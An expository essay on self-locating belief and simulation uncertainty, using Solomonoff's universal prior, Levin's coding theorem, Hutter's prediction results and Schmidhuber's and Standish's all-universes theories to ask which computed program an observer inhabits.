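# Self-locating belief and whether one lives in a single computed program

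## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-locating belief is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. People usually form such beliefs easily, but doing so becomes difficult when several quite different processes could each have produced everything a person has ever experienced. The theory of computation can describe this situation exactly.

Suppose that a long string of zeros and ones records everything a woman named Anna has seen, heard and felt up to now. Three different computer programs could output this string. The physics program computes a whole universe from its laws and starting state, finds Anna in it, and outputs what she experiences. The simulation program computes a different universe, whose inhabitants have built a computer and are running a model of Anna's life on it, and outputs what the Anna in the model experiences. The printing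 program computes no universe and simply prints the string, which is stored inside it. The three outputs are identical so far, and Anna can't tell the programs apart by anything she remembers or sees. Which one is she in?

She may be in exactly one of them, with no way to find out which. Or she may be in all of them, in which case the question rests on a false assumption. The answer could matter to her, because the programs match only in the past. The owners of the model could change its weather tomorrow, and the printing program could print nothing but zeros from then on. It is also not obvious that physics can help. *Law without law* (2017) describes a similar case, in which someone scans a person in full detail and runs the scan in one or more virtual worlds. In that case, the physical composition of the body or the computer seems to be the wrong sort of information for predicting whether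 the person will wake up in a simulation, and in which one.

### Knowing the world and not one's place in it

The standard everyday example of a self-locating belief comes from the philosopher John Perry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with it. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and Perry finally realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that someone with a torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

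The philosopher David Lewis gave a purer example, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. In an image that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from the literature, they have the whole map but no "you are here" arrow.

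Anna's position is like theirs if all the programs are running, because she could then know the complete list and still not know which one she is in. If only one is running, she is just uncertain about what exists, which is an ordinary kind of ignorance.

### Machines, programs and pointers

A universal machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) uses one that reads bits from an input tape in one direction only and writes its output on another tape, where it cannot change a bit once it is written. A program for this machine is a string of bits on the input tape, and its length is the number of bits. The description length of a thing is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

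Treating a life as a string of bits is an idealisation. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) assumes that an observer's experience is a single binary sequence that grows over time. This is literally true of a robot whose camera feeds a file, and Hutter suggests that the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could serve as the sequence for humans.

Hutter also splits the physics program into two parts. One, q, computes the universe. The other, s, takes that universe as its input, locates a particular observer in it, and extracts what that observer perceives. Later writers call a part like s a pointer. Locating the observer takes few bits. If some 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, 75 bits pick out the Sun from a list of them. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits.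 For comparison, Hutter's rule-of-thumb guess for the known laws of physics is ten pages of code, about 20,000 bytes, which might shrink to a tenth of that. But the pointer must also turn a patch of matter into a stream of experience, and the number of bits needed for that is much harder to estimate.

An address can describe a position relative to a landmark instead of listing index numbers. Matolcsi, in *probabilities are not the right concept*, suggests naming the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which as far as anyone knows is in a human laboratory, and then giving a distance from it in years and kilometres. The simulation program also has a pointer, which leads to a computer in the builders' universe and then to the person inside it.

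A commenter on Matolcsi's post doubts that the physics program is the shortest of the three, even though the laws look compact and a lifetime of raw experience does not. A full simulation has to specify the starting conditions of the universe and the outcomes of all the quantum events in a person's past, which may take more bits than the uncompressed stream of experience. The commenter suspects that the best programs resemble a clever predictor of the next bit more than a world with a pointer, but has no such program to show and allows that a partial simulation might escape the objection. No algorithm finds the shortest program for an arbitrary string, so we cannot rely on a mechanical search to find it. It seems wise to treat "laws plus pointer" as only a plausible picture of the leading programs.

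### Rules that count observers

Anna may also be unsure what time it is. *Observation Selection Theory* defines an observer-moment as a brief time-segment of an observer. Its example is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer ever to exist, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Twice as many of his observer-moments fall in Room 1 as in Room 2, so at each moment he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1.

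That sum is easy because the number of observer-moments is known. Two well-known rules apply when the number of observers is uncertain.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in one's reference class, the group of observers one counts oneself among. If a fair coin toss creates two observers on heads and one on tails, an observer using SSA who knows only this gives heads a probability of 1/2.

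The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one should favour worlds in proportion to how many observers in them could be oneself. In the same coin case, it gives heads a probability of 2/3 because the heads world has twice as many such observers.

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms through a chance fluctuation of matter and has false memories. Some cosmological models predict a great many of them, which raises the question of whether a person could sensibly hold any degree of belief in being one. *Law without law* discusses this question.

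### The universal prior

A different approach starts from programs instead of observers. It gives each program a weight that depends on its length, where the rules above, like the simulation argument, work from head counts. The weighting goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, and Leonid Levin put it on a rigorous footing a few years later. It assigns to every finite string x the number

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x*.

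Here x is the string observed so far, in this case Anna's experience. U is the universal machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. The expression U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x, and the asterisk stands for whatever follows. The sum includes only what Troiani and Murfet call minimal programs, meaning that U has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Without this restriction, the sum would count each program again for every string of unread bits that could be added to its end.

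The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin ℓ(p) times. M(x) is therefore the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its input. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight.

The same numbers can be derived without random input, by taking a weighted average over a very broad class of probabilistic hypotheses, roughly all those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a theorem that the two methods yield exactly the same family of functions. These functions therefore describe both a single machine with random input on its tape and a reasoner who hedges across every hypothesis in the class.

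To predict the next bit, one divides. As Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the rule, the probability of the bit b after x is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is x with b added at the end. Take some invented numbers. Let the physics program have 1,000 bits and the simulation program 1,003, and let every other program that fits be too long to matter. The weights stand at eight to one. If the physics program outputs 0 next and the simulation program outputs 1, Anna should expect 0 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9. With real strings the rule behaves much as one would hope: after a long enough run of ones, it puts the probability of a further run of ones, of any fixed length, close to 1.

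Some programs output x and then run for ever without writing another bit. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. This makes M a "semimeasure" rather than a true probability measure. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a standard correction, which rescales the values at each step so that the probabilities add up to 1 and keeps the guarantees of good prediction.

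A more serious limitation is that nobody can compute M exactly. One can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a running total whenever its output turns out to begin with x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), but a program that has output nothing for a billion steps may still produce x, so one never knows how much is missing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this point about "semi-computable" quantities in general. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. The ratio can rise or fall as the totals grow, so a later estimate may be further from the truth than an earlier one.

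No program can compute M's predictions, by an argument that Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam. Suppose some computable method learned to predict every sequence that a program can generate. One could then build a sequence by running the method at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, since the method is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. M does learn to predict every computable sequence, so its predictions cannot be computable.

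The value of M also depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so description lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, though this constant can be large. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, the ratio between the probabilities from two machines can be anything, depending on which machines one picks. Anna's odds of eight to one in favour of the physics program would reverse on a machine with the simulation program built in as a short instruction.

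### Three answers

Anna can respond to her situation in at least three ways, and discussions of it often run them together.

Anna can commit to one program. Under one such rule, stated by Hutter, she selects the pair of a universe and an observer program that has the smallest total length among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, and forecasts from it. With the invented numbers, she picks the physics program and is certain of seeing 0. If she sees 1 instead, she has observed something she gave no chance. In general, her risk depends on the gap between the shortest program's weight and the total weight of all the programs that fit. Hutter acknowledges this danger and says the remedy is to keep every theory that fits and weight each by its length.

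She can instead hold that exactly one program produces her observations and that she does not know which. This is the view of one unknown program. The weights then measure her uncertainty about which program it is. "I am in a simulation" is either true or false, and 1/9 is her degree of belief that it is true.

On the ensemble view, Anna is in all the programs that produce her observations, each with its own weight. "I am in a simulation" is then true of part of her, and that part has a weight of 1/9. Writers on the subject call such a weight a measure, and some interpret it as a degree of existence. When the next bit comes, one successor of Anna sees 0 and another sees 1, and the first has eight times the measure of the second. Anna does not learn from the bit which program was hers all along, because she was in all of them.

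Anna expects 0 with probability 8/9 on either of the last two views. Both use M and the division rule, and neither the mathematics nor any stream of observations will favour one over the other. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) uses the conditional form of M to assign probabilities to an observer's future experiences "without any ontological claim" that the machines or the computations exist.

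The two readings need different explanations, and *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* describes them for possible worlds in general. If all worlds are real and probabilities express beliefs about which one a person is in, there seems to be no reason, before any observation, to favour one world over another. Yet the weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. If the weights instead measure how real each world is, it seems arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others. Anna would then have to explain why a universe should exist half as much because its program is one bit longer on a machine that somebody had to choose.

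## Theorems on one program against the sum of all programs, 1964 to 2011

If the shortest program that fits Anna's observations has nearly all the weight, she might expect to lose little by committing to it. Solomonoff's 1964 paper made it possible to ask, as precise mathematical questions, how much weight that program has and how well it predicts. Most of the answers below date from the five decades that followed.

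### Four programs that fit

Suppose exactly four programs output what Anna has observed so far, and their lengths are 10, 12, 12 and 13 bits. Real programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the odds. The weights are in the ratio 8:2:2:1, so the shortest program has 8/13 of the total weight, or about 62%.

We can also express this share in bits. The four programs together give the observations 13/8 times the weight that the shortest gives them alone, so dropping the other three lowers the base-2 logarithm of the weight by log2(13/8), or about 0.7 bits. We call this difference the gap. A gap of 1 bit means the shortest program has half the total weight, and a gap of 10 bits means it has about a thousandth.

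Now let the 10-bit program and one of the 12-bit programs output 1 next, while the other two output 0. The sum gives 1 a probability of (8 + 2)/13 = 10/13, or about 77%. If Anna commits to the shortest program, she is certain that the next output will be 1.

A common penalty for a forecast is −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened. If the next bit is 1, Anna's penalty is zero under commitment and log2(13/10), about 0.4 bits, under the sum. If the next bit is 0, her penalty is log2(13/3), about 2.1 bits, under the sum and infinite under commitment, because she gave that bit a probability of zero. In practice she would drop the refuted program and move to the 12-bit one that got the bit right. But if she had bet at the odds her certainty implied, she would already have lost everything she had.

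### Outputs that end

Infinitely many programs fit any string, and the long ones could in principle outweigh the shortest by sheer number. About a million programs of 30 bits each (2^20 of them) weigh as much together as a single program of 10 bits. In the 1970s Levin proved that this can't go far when the output comes to an end. Let P(x) be the summed weight of all programs that output exactly x and then halt, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest one. Levin's coding theorem is

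−log2 P(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + c,

where c depends on the universal machine but not on x. The left half is trivial, since the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. By the right half, if a million 30-bit programs output x, then some program of at most 10 + c bits also does. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) calls this link between the number of programs and the length of the shortest "miraculous". *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also points to independent work by Gregory Chaitin, who gave credit to N. Pippenger.

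*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) constructs the short program by assigning intervals of the line from 0 to 1 to outputs. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight found so far for each output. Whenever the total for some x passes a new power of two, 2^(−k), the algorithm assigns x an interval of length 2^(−k−1) from the left end of the unused part of the line. The powers of two below P(x) add up to less than 2P(x), and each interval is half as long as its power of two, so the intervals for x have a total length of less than P(x). The values P(x) for all outputs add up to at most 1, so the space never runs out.

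Each interval contains a block of numbers whose binary expansions all begin with the same string of bits, and that string can serve as a program. A special machine reads the string, repeats the allocation, and prints the x whose interval contains the block. The largest interval that x receives is longer than P(x)/4, so it contains a block whose string has at most −log2 P(x) + 4 bits. A universal machine can simulate the special one after reading a prefix of fixed length, and that length is the rest of c.

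So for finished outputs the gap never exceeds c, and the shortest program always holds at least a fixed fraction of the weight. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, reports a suggestion that the theorem ties Bayes's theorem to Occam's razor. The suggestion is natural, because a Bayesian adds up the weights of all the explanations and a follower of Occam picks the simplest. But Anna's experience is an unfinished output. She wants to know what comes next, so she needs the programs that output her past and then continue.

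### Outputs that go on

For a growing stream, the relevant sum is M(x), which adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. If Km(x) is the length of the shortest of these programs, the gap is Km(x) + log2 M(x). For the four programs, this is 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 bits. Levin conjectured in 1973 that a constant limits this gap too, but Péter Gács refuted the conjecture in 1983. Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005) states Gács's result as follows: the gap exceeds any given constant for infinitely many strings x. For some possible records of experience, then, the shortest program has less than a thousandth of the weight, and for others it has less than a millionth.

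The way space is allocated suggests why the two cases differ. For finished outputs, each x can have its own interval anywhere on the line. In a stream, a program that outputs x followed by 0 has also output x, so the spaces for x0 and x1 must both lie inside the space for x. Weight arrives in small pieces, and nobody can compute in advance how much more a string will receive. Any room we leave around a piece for later growth may be wasted, because the growth may never come. If we leave none, later pieces end up scattered. A short program corresponds to a large unbroken block, and a string can have a lot of space in total without having any large block.

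The known upper and lower bounds on the gap are far apart. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin showed in 1970 that the gap is at most 2 log2 Km(x) plus a constant. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, that allows about 20 bits, so the program might hold only a millionth of the weight even before one adds the constant. Gács's proof gave a lower bound that grows with the length of the string like a version of the inverse Ackermann function, which stays in single digits for any length that could occur in practice. Day raised the lower bound to the order of log log of the length, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2011. Leaving constants aside, this still reaches 10 only for strings of about 2^1024 bits, more than any life contains. The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee, but they are no evidence that Anna's own gap is large.

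Levin also proved a positive result. If a stream is random relative to a law that a computer could use to generate streams, with or without random choices, the gap stays below a fixed ceiling however long the stream runs. Random here means that the stream passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Almost every stream that such a law produces is random in this sense, so if Anna lives in a world with computable laws, the shortest program's share of the weight will almost certainly never fall below some positive level. But the ceiling depends on the whole infinite stream, and she has only the beginning of it. She can reasonably believe that a ceiling exists without knowing whether it is 1 bit or 60.

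### Close weights and distant forecasts

Even a small gap would not show how well the shortest program predicts, because the gap is between weights for the past, and a forecast depends on a ratio of weights. Hutter's main conclusion is that the closeness of two weightings does not imply that they predict about equally well, although earlier writers had often made this inference.

Hutter studies a milder rule than outright commitment. The score of each possible next bit is the weight of the shortest program that outputs the past followed by that bit, divided by the weight of the shortest program that fits the past. For the four programs, a next bit of 1 scores 1, because the 10-bit program outputs it, and a next bit of 0 scores 2^(−12)/2^(−10) = 1/4. The scores add up to 5/4, so they aren't probabilities, but rescaling them gives 4/5 and 1/5, close to the sum's 10/13 and 3/13.

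If some program of finite length outputs the entire stream, the rule gives the true next bit a score below 1 no more times than there are bits in the shortest such program. But it may also give the false bit a score of 1.

Hutter builds a universal machine on which this happens for a very long time. If a program's first 64 bits are all zeros, the machine outputs zeros forever. If they are all ones, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. Every other 64-bit string encodes a time step, and the machine outputs zeros until that step and ones from then on. Suppose Anna sees only zeros. At every step, one 64-bit program continues with zeros forever and another switches to ones immediately. The two are equally short, so 0 and 1 both score 1. By Hutter's count, the rule makes 2^64 − 2 errors, about 18 billion billion, on the simplest possible stream. Someone who commits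 to a single shortest program does no better if she breaks ties badly, because each time one program fails she can pick the one that is due to switch next.

The sum over all programs predicts well on the same machine. At step t, about 2^64 − t of the 64-bit programs still fit, and only one of them is about to switch. M therefore gives a switch a probability of about 1/(2^64 − t), and these probabilities add up to about 44 over the whole period. Nearly all the programs that fit are right about the next bit, even though all but one are wrong about the distant future, and Anna can use this fact only if she counts the programs.

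The shortest-program rule fails in a different way on noisy sequences. Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, considers a process that outputs 1 with probability 3/8 at every step. The rule's scores are always 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because each is a ratio of powers of two, so they always miss 3/8 by at least 1/8. Rescaling the scores does not fix this, since every value the rule can then produce misses a probability of 5/12 by at least 1/12. The probabilities from M do converge to the true ones. A single program that fits a noisy stream has to reproduce the noise so far, and its next output may be no guide to the noise to come.

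Neither example shows that the shortest program predicts badly in ordinary life. Hutter says he is not suggesting that the rule fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he considers it plausible that mild extra assumptions would be enough to prove that it works. But the rule lacks a general guarantee like the one the sum has. The coding theorem, which concerns finished outputs, does not provide one, because a rule based on K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, fails completely at prediction.

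### The cost of keeping every program

The guarantee for the sum follows in two steps from the definition of M. Suppose Anna predicts each bit with M and pays −log2 of the probability that she gave to the bit she then sees. Each of those probabilities is a ratio, M of the longer string over M of the shorter one. When one multiplies the ratios, everything cancels except the last numerator. Her total loss over n bits is therefore

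−log2 M(x₁x₂…xₙ).

Let p be any program whose output begins with these n bits. Its weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is one of the terms in M, so M is at least that large, and Anna's total loss is at most ℓ(p) bits, the length of p. Someone who knew p from the start would have lost nothing, so Anna loses at most ℓ(p) bits more by not knowing it, however long she lives. If p gets some bit wrong, someone who relied on it has an infinite loss, and Anna does better.

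Suppose a physics program of 1,000 bits outputs her whole life. Whenever M gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, she loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Hutter proves a related limit. If we take one minus the probability M gives each actual bit, the sum over all bits is at most ln 2 times the length of the program, about 693 here. The errors can come at any time, even late in her life.

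The same calculation works from the middle of a life, where the gap also limits how much Anna can lose by predicting from the sum. In the example of the four programs, she will lose at most log2(13/8), or 0.7 bits, over all her future forecasts if the 10-bit program is right about everything from now on. The limit is 2.7 bits if one of the 12-bit programs is right, and 3.7 bits if the 13-bit program is. Committing to the 10-bit program can reduce her loss by at most 0.7 bits, but it exposes her to an unlimited loss. That seems a poor choice unless she has some reason besides length to trust that program.

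Noisy streams need another form of the bound, since even the best predictor has some loss on a coin toss. Let μ be a computable process that generates the stream at random, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The form that Wan and Mei give uses the squared difference between M's probability of a 0 and the true one, averaged over the streams that μ might produce. The sum of these averages over all steps is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so M's probabilities approach the true ones.

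These bounds tell against commitment. They cannot separate the other two views, which both predict with M.

### Programs that never differ

M learns to predict the stream. It doesn't follow that the weight collects on one program, and in some cases it cannot.

Take two programs, p and q, that output the same bits for ever. Whatever Anna sees, it either refutes both or refutes neither. As long as they fit, the odds between them are

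2^(−ℓ(p)) / 2^(−ℓ(q)) = 2^(ℓ(q) − ℓ(p)),

and no observation appears in this expression. In Bayesian terms, each piece of evidence is exactly as likely under p as under q, so the odds stay where the prior put them.

Let p be the physics program. Let q be p inside a 50-bit wrapper that computes an outer world, puts a computer in it, and has that computer run p and pass on its output unchanged. At the start, q is 2^50 (about a million billion) times less likely than p, and it stays so permanently. Even if the stars rearranged themselves one night to spell out that Anna lives in a simulation, the odds between p and q would not change, because p would have output the same stars. The odds can change for simulators who choose what their subjects see, since their programs can produce different output from p.

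The figure of 2^50 applies to one pair of programs, not to simulation in general. A thousand different wrappers of 50 bits each would together be only about 2^40 times less likely than the bare program, and shorter wrappers would have more weight. In the forum thread *Solomonoff’s solipsism*, a commenter points out that infinitely many programs that compute a larger world fit the data at any given time, and that all of them have some weight. The thread began with the claim that Solomonoff's method makes it certain that nobody else exists, since each hypothesis yields only a single sequence of states. The reply is that the sequence is only the program's output, and the program may compute a whole universe with other people in it to produce that output. Another program might produce the same sequence without computing anyone else, and if so, Anna's odds of having company rather than being alone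 would depend only on the lengths of the two programs.

On the view that there is one unknown program, the odds mean that Anna should give the wrapped program a tiny degree of belief and never revise it relative to the bare one. On the ensemble view, a tiny part of her is in the simulation, and the ratio of that part to the part in the bare program never changes. A rule that selects one theory, such as Hutter's, discards the wrapper at once. That does not harm prediction here, because every bet that Anna could settle by observation pays the same in both programs. The odds matter only if she cares about something she can never observe, such as whether an outer world or other minds exist.

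A belief with this structure may not be knowledge of anything, because its strength comes entirely from the 50 bits, which Anna did not find by observation.

### The choice of universal machine

The 50 bits also depend on the machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence, since a fixed translating prefix of c bits lets one universal machine run any program written for another. This limit is reassuring for prediction. If p has 1,000 bits on Anna's machine, someone with a different machine can write p with at most 1,000 + c bits, and by the mixture bound that person's total loss over a whole lifetime of forecasts is at most 1,000 + c bits.

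This does not happen for programs with equal output. We can show this by building a second machine, V, from Anna's machine, which we call U. If the input begins with a 0, V puts the 50-bit wrapper in front of the remaining input and runs the result on U. If the input begins with 51 ones, V runs the remaining input unchanged on U. V is universal because it can run every program that U can. The table gives the lengths of the two programs on each machine.

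| Program | Length on U | Length on V |
|---|---|---|
| Physics program, bare | 1,000 bits | 1,051 bits |
| Physics program in the wrapper | 1,050 bits | 1,001 bits |

The bare program is 2^50 times more likely than the wrapped program on U, and 2^50 times less likely on V. The two programs would make Anna and a user of V disagree only about which program is likelier, and no experience could bring them to agree. Sterkenburg's point that the choice of machine can produce any ratio of probabilities for a given string is perhaps less troubling than this, because further data can reduce that difference.

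V is only 51 bits away from U, a distance the theory normally treats as negligible, though V might be called a trick because its designer put the wrapper in by hand. Hutter relies on the same allowance for his machine with the 64-bit dates. That machine needs a 64-bit word in front of any program for an ordinary machine, and Hutter argues that it is still as reasonable as the ordinary machine. Anyone who accepts a tolerance of 64 bits can't also treat a difference of 50 bits between two programs as a fact about the world.

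Excluding machines like V would require a criterion for which universal machines are simple or natural. Program length would be a circular criterion, because the length of a machine's description depends on the machine that reads it. One could instead choose by intuition, and most people would probably prefer U to V. Hutter lists the question of which Turing machines are natural as an open problem.

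## Finding oneself among all computed universes, 1997 to 2010

The odds between two programs with equal output depend on the choice of machine, and no experience can change them. This might be a reason to suppose that all programs run, instead of choosing between them. From 1997 onwards, several writers worked out what follows from that supposition. One short program can run every other program, so a complete list of what exists takes very little information to specify, but it is hard to say where in the list a particular person is.

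### One program that runs the rest

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer. The programs are listed from shortest to longest. The computer spends every second step on program 1, every second remaining step on program 2, and so on. No program has to finish before the next one starts, so every step of every universe is eventually computed. The inhabitants of a universe cannot notice the delays between its steps, because their clocks are part of the computation.

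The program that computes every universe is very short, since it only has to list all programs and run them in turns. Most single universes need a much longer program. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than n, because there are too few short programs. A typical history, written as a string of bits, therefore needs a program about as long as itself. Schmidhuber concludes that computing every universe takes less information than computing one arbitrarily chosen universe.

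The same applies to quantum events. If their outcomes are truly random, a program that computes only our history has to store them all, while the program that runs everything computes every outcome and so doesn't need to store any. In Schmidhuber's picture, separate programs give identical results for some time and then begin to differ, as Anna's do, so no world splits.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber's longer paper of 2000, contains an argument for the ensemble. If only one universe existed and chance had selected it, the selection would need random bits, which have no compact explanation, so part of the world would remain unexplained. Running every program removes the need to select. This favours the ensemble if Anna wants a short account of what exists, but the ensemble does not explain why she sees this particular noise and not some other.

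Running every program does not settle how much weight each one gets. In the scheme above, program number k gets a share 2^(−k) of the steps. A 10-bit program comes after the 1,023 shorter ones, so its share is at most 2^(−1024), although its weight in the universal prior is 2^(−10). Schmidhuber also describes a schedule called FAST, adapted from a search method of Levin's, which slows a program of description length K by a factor of about 2^(K+1) and so roughly divides time by length. The same universes exist under both schedules. In 1997 Schmidhuber simply assumes the universal prior. Our history has been regular so far, though it could have been much noisier. Under that prior, a short program probably produced it, and we may hope that the regularity will continue.

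### Weights from the reader of the string

*Why Occam's Razor* (Standish, 2018), which first circulated in 2000, does not use the Great Programmer's machine. It starts with all infinite strings of bits and gives each string equal weight. Specifying the complete set takes no information, because it leaves every bit open. An observer reads a string from its beginning and attaches a meaning to what she has read so far. She has to reach each meaning in a finite time, so it can depend on only finitely many bits. If a meaning depends on the first 10 bits alone, one string in 2^10 has it, and if it depends on the first 13, one string in 2^13 does. Adding up these shares gives a sum of the same form as M, with the observer in the place of U. Simple meanings are therefore common, even though the equal weights did not favor short descriptions.

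Standish uses this to answer the White Rabbit paradox, an old objection to theories in which everything exists. The objection, named after Lewis Carroll's character, is that there seem to be far more ways for the world to behave bizarrely tomorrow than to carry on as before. Standish replies that these bizarre continuations are many, but each takes a very long description. For air to condense into a fire-breathing dragon, the string would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules. Even at one bit per molecule, that continuation has a weight of about 2^(−10^30).

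This leaves the choice of machine to the observer rather than settling it. If Anna and a friend read strings differently, they will assign different weights, and neither can appeal to a reading that both must accept. Weighting the strings equally is a further assumption, since a set can take no information to specify and still come without weights. Even if simple universes weigh the most individually, inferring that we should be in one requires a bound on the total weight of the complex ones. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that this inference can fail. Under one extension of the universal prior to machines that may revise their output, the most complex universes together keep a positive share of the weight, however high the threshold for counting as complex.

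### Theories that contain everything and predict nothing

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a formula for the probability that Anna is in a given universe. The formula rules out universes that don't contain her and makes the probability of each remaining universe proportional to its prior probability. It has no term for how hard it is to find her inside a universe.

Taken literally, the formula ranks the program that runs everything above any longer program that computes only the physics we know. The first program is very short, and it also computes a universe of sorts that contains Anna. But that universe contains Anna with every possible future, so she would learn nothing about tomorrow from knowing that she lives there.

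Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything* is about this difficulty. Theories of the world have grown from a child's belief that it is the centre of everything to an Earth-centred and then a Sun-centred cosmos, and on to galaxies and multiverses. Each enlargement raised a new question about why we are here and not elsewhere, but for a long time better predictions more than made up for that. Hutter argues that past some point, theories of larger worlds predict less, and eventually nothing.

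Two deliberately absurd theories show the end point. Code the entire history of the universe as one long string, like a high-resolution film from the big bang to a big crunch. An infinite series of coin tosses will contain that string somewhere, so the series is a perfect description of our world. Anyone who dislikes chance can write the natural numbers in binary one after another, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, to get

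11011100101110111…

The decimal version is called Champernowne's number. This sequence also contains every finite string, including the film, and a few lines of code can print it. That code is a shorter description of what exists than any physical theory.

To predict anything from the list, one needs an address, which is a position in the list. If Anna knew that she was at the centre of the pattern 001011011, she could predict 0010 on her left and 1011 on her right. But the numbers appear in order, so the film, read as a binary number, is its own position, and giving the address means giving the whole film. Lee Smolin's theory that black holes produce universes with other properties has a milder form of the same defect. It implies that a universe like ours exists somewhere, but it predicts little about ours until someone specifies which one it is.

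### Including the observer in the length

Hutter's remedy is to count the address as part of the theory. This is why the selection rule minimises Length(q) + Length(s) over the pairs that fit, and not just the length of the universe program q. The observer program s turns the universe into the stream of observations, o:

o = U(s, U(q)).

The table shows where the information goes in four of Hutter's examples.

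| Theory | What q contains | What s contains |
|---|---|---|
| All binary numbers in order | A few lines of code | The entire history of the universe |
| All programs | A short program that takes turns | A full theory of physics, and a place in the world |
| Standard model with gravity | Laws and about 20 measured constants | A place in the world |
| String theory | More elegant laws | The way the extra dimensions fold up, and a place in the world |

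For a person in an ordinary cosmos the place is cheap, since Hutter needs only 111 bits to pick out one human. As a probability this is 2^(−111), about 4 in 10^34. It may look as though modern astronomy starts with a crippling handicap, but every theory with the same stars and people has it. Compare two such theories with universe programs of 20,000 and 20,010 bits. Their odds are

2^(−20,000−111) / 2^(−20,010−111) = 2^10,

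and the 111 bits cancel. However small the chance of being Anna in particular, it says nothing about which of the two theories is right.

The cancellation fails when two theories need observer programs of different lengths, as in Hutter's treatment of Copernicus. In the Sun-centred theory, the observer program s needs 3 bits to pick out the Earth among eight planets, plus code to convert positions around the Sun into what an astronomer on Earth sees. The Sun-centred theory is better if its universe program is shorter by more than this added length. Hutter also adds the length of a table of corrections to any theory that gets some observations wrong, which counts further against an Earth-centred theory that makes more errors.

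A theory in which Anna is the only person who has ever existed could save most of the 111 bits. But its program would still have to produce her conversations, her books and the night sky, and doing this without computing other people and stars would probably make the program longer by much more than 111 bits.

To account for chance events, Hutter adds −log2 P(o) bits to the length of a theory that gives the observations o a probability P(o). One of his examples is the start of π in binary, whose first 28 digits are 1100100100001111110110101010. The theory that they came from a fair coin is very short, but Hutter adds 28 bits to its length for these digits and one more for every digit that follows. The program for π is longer, but nothing is added to its length, so with enough digits its total is smaller.

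This means that Schmidhuber's saving helps the Great Programmer but not Anna. Suppose our history contains a million random quantum outcomes. A program for this history alone has to store a million bits. A program for all the histories stores none of these bits, but the observer program then needs a million bits to specify which history Anna is in. For prediction, "all outcomes occur" and "one outcome occurred at random" therefore have about the same length.

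### The constant price of running everything

The same bookkeeping can be done exactly for the program that runs all programs. Hutter writes their outputs as an infinite table with one row for each program and one column for each bit. Reading the table along its diagonals turns it into a single string. A short program, here called E, prints this string.

Now take any pair (q, s) that fits Anna's observations. To get the same observations out of E, use an observer program made of three parts, r, q and s. The part r is a fixed routine. It uses q as a label to find a row of the table, collects the bits of that row from their scattered positions in the string, and passes them on to s. That row is the universe U(q), so s outputs exactly what it did before. The total length is

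Length(E) + Length(r) + Length(q) + Length(s).

The first two terms don't depend on q or s. If they come to 400 bits, a pair of 25,000 bits grows to 25,400, and a pair of a million bits grows to 1,000,400. Some programs never write some of their bits, and Hutter leaves those places in the table blank. An observer program stops when it needs a blank bit, so it can't reproduce a complete record of experience.

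Anyone asking which single program Anna inhabits can therefore always answer E. This answer fits everything she has seen and adds only a constant to the description length. Her uncertainty about which universe exists then becomes uncertainty about which row she is in, the kind of ignorance that Lewis's two gods had. The view that there is one unknown program is thus compatible with the ensemble view, since the one program may be E, and many copies of Anna inside E may have equal claims to be her.

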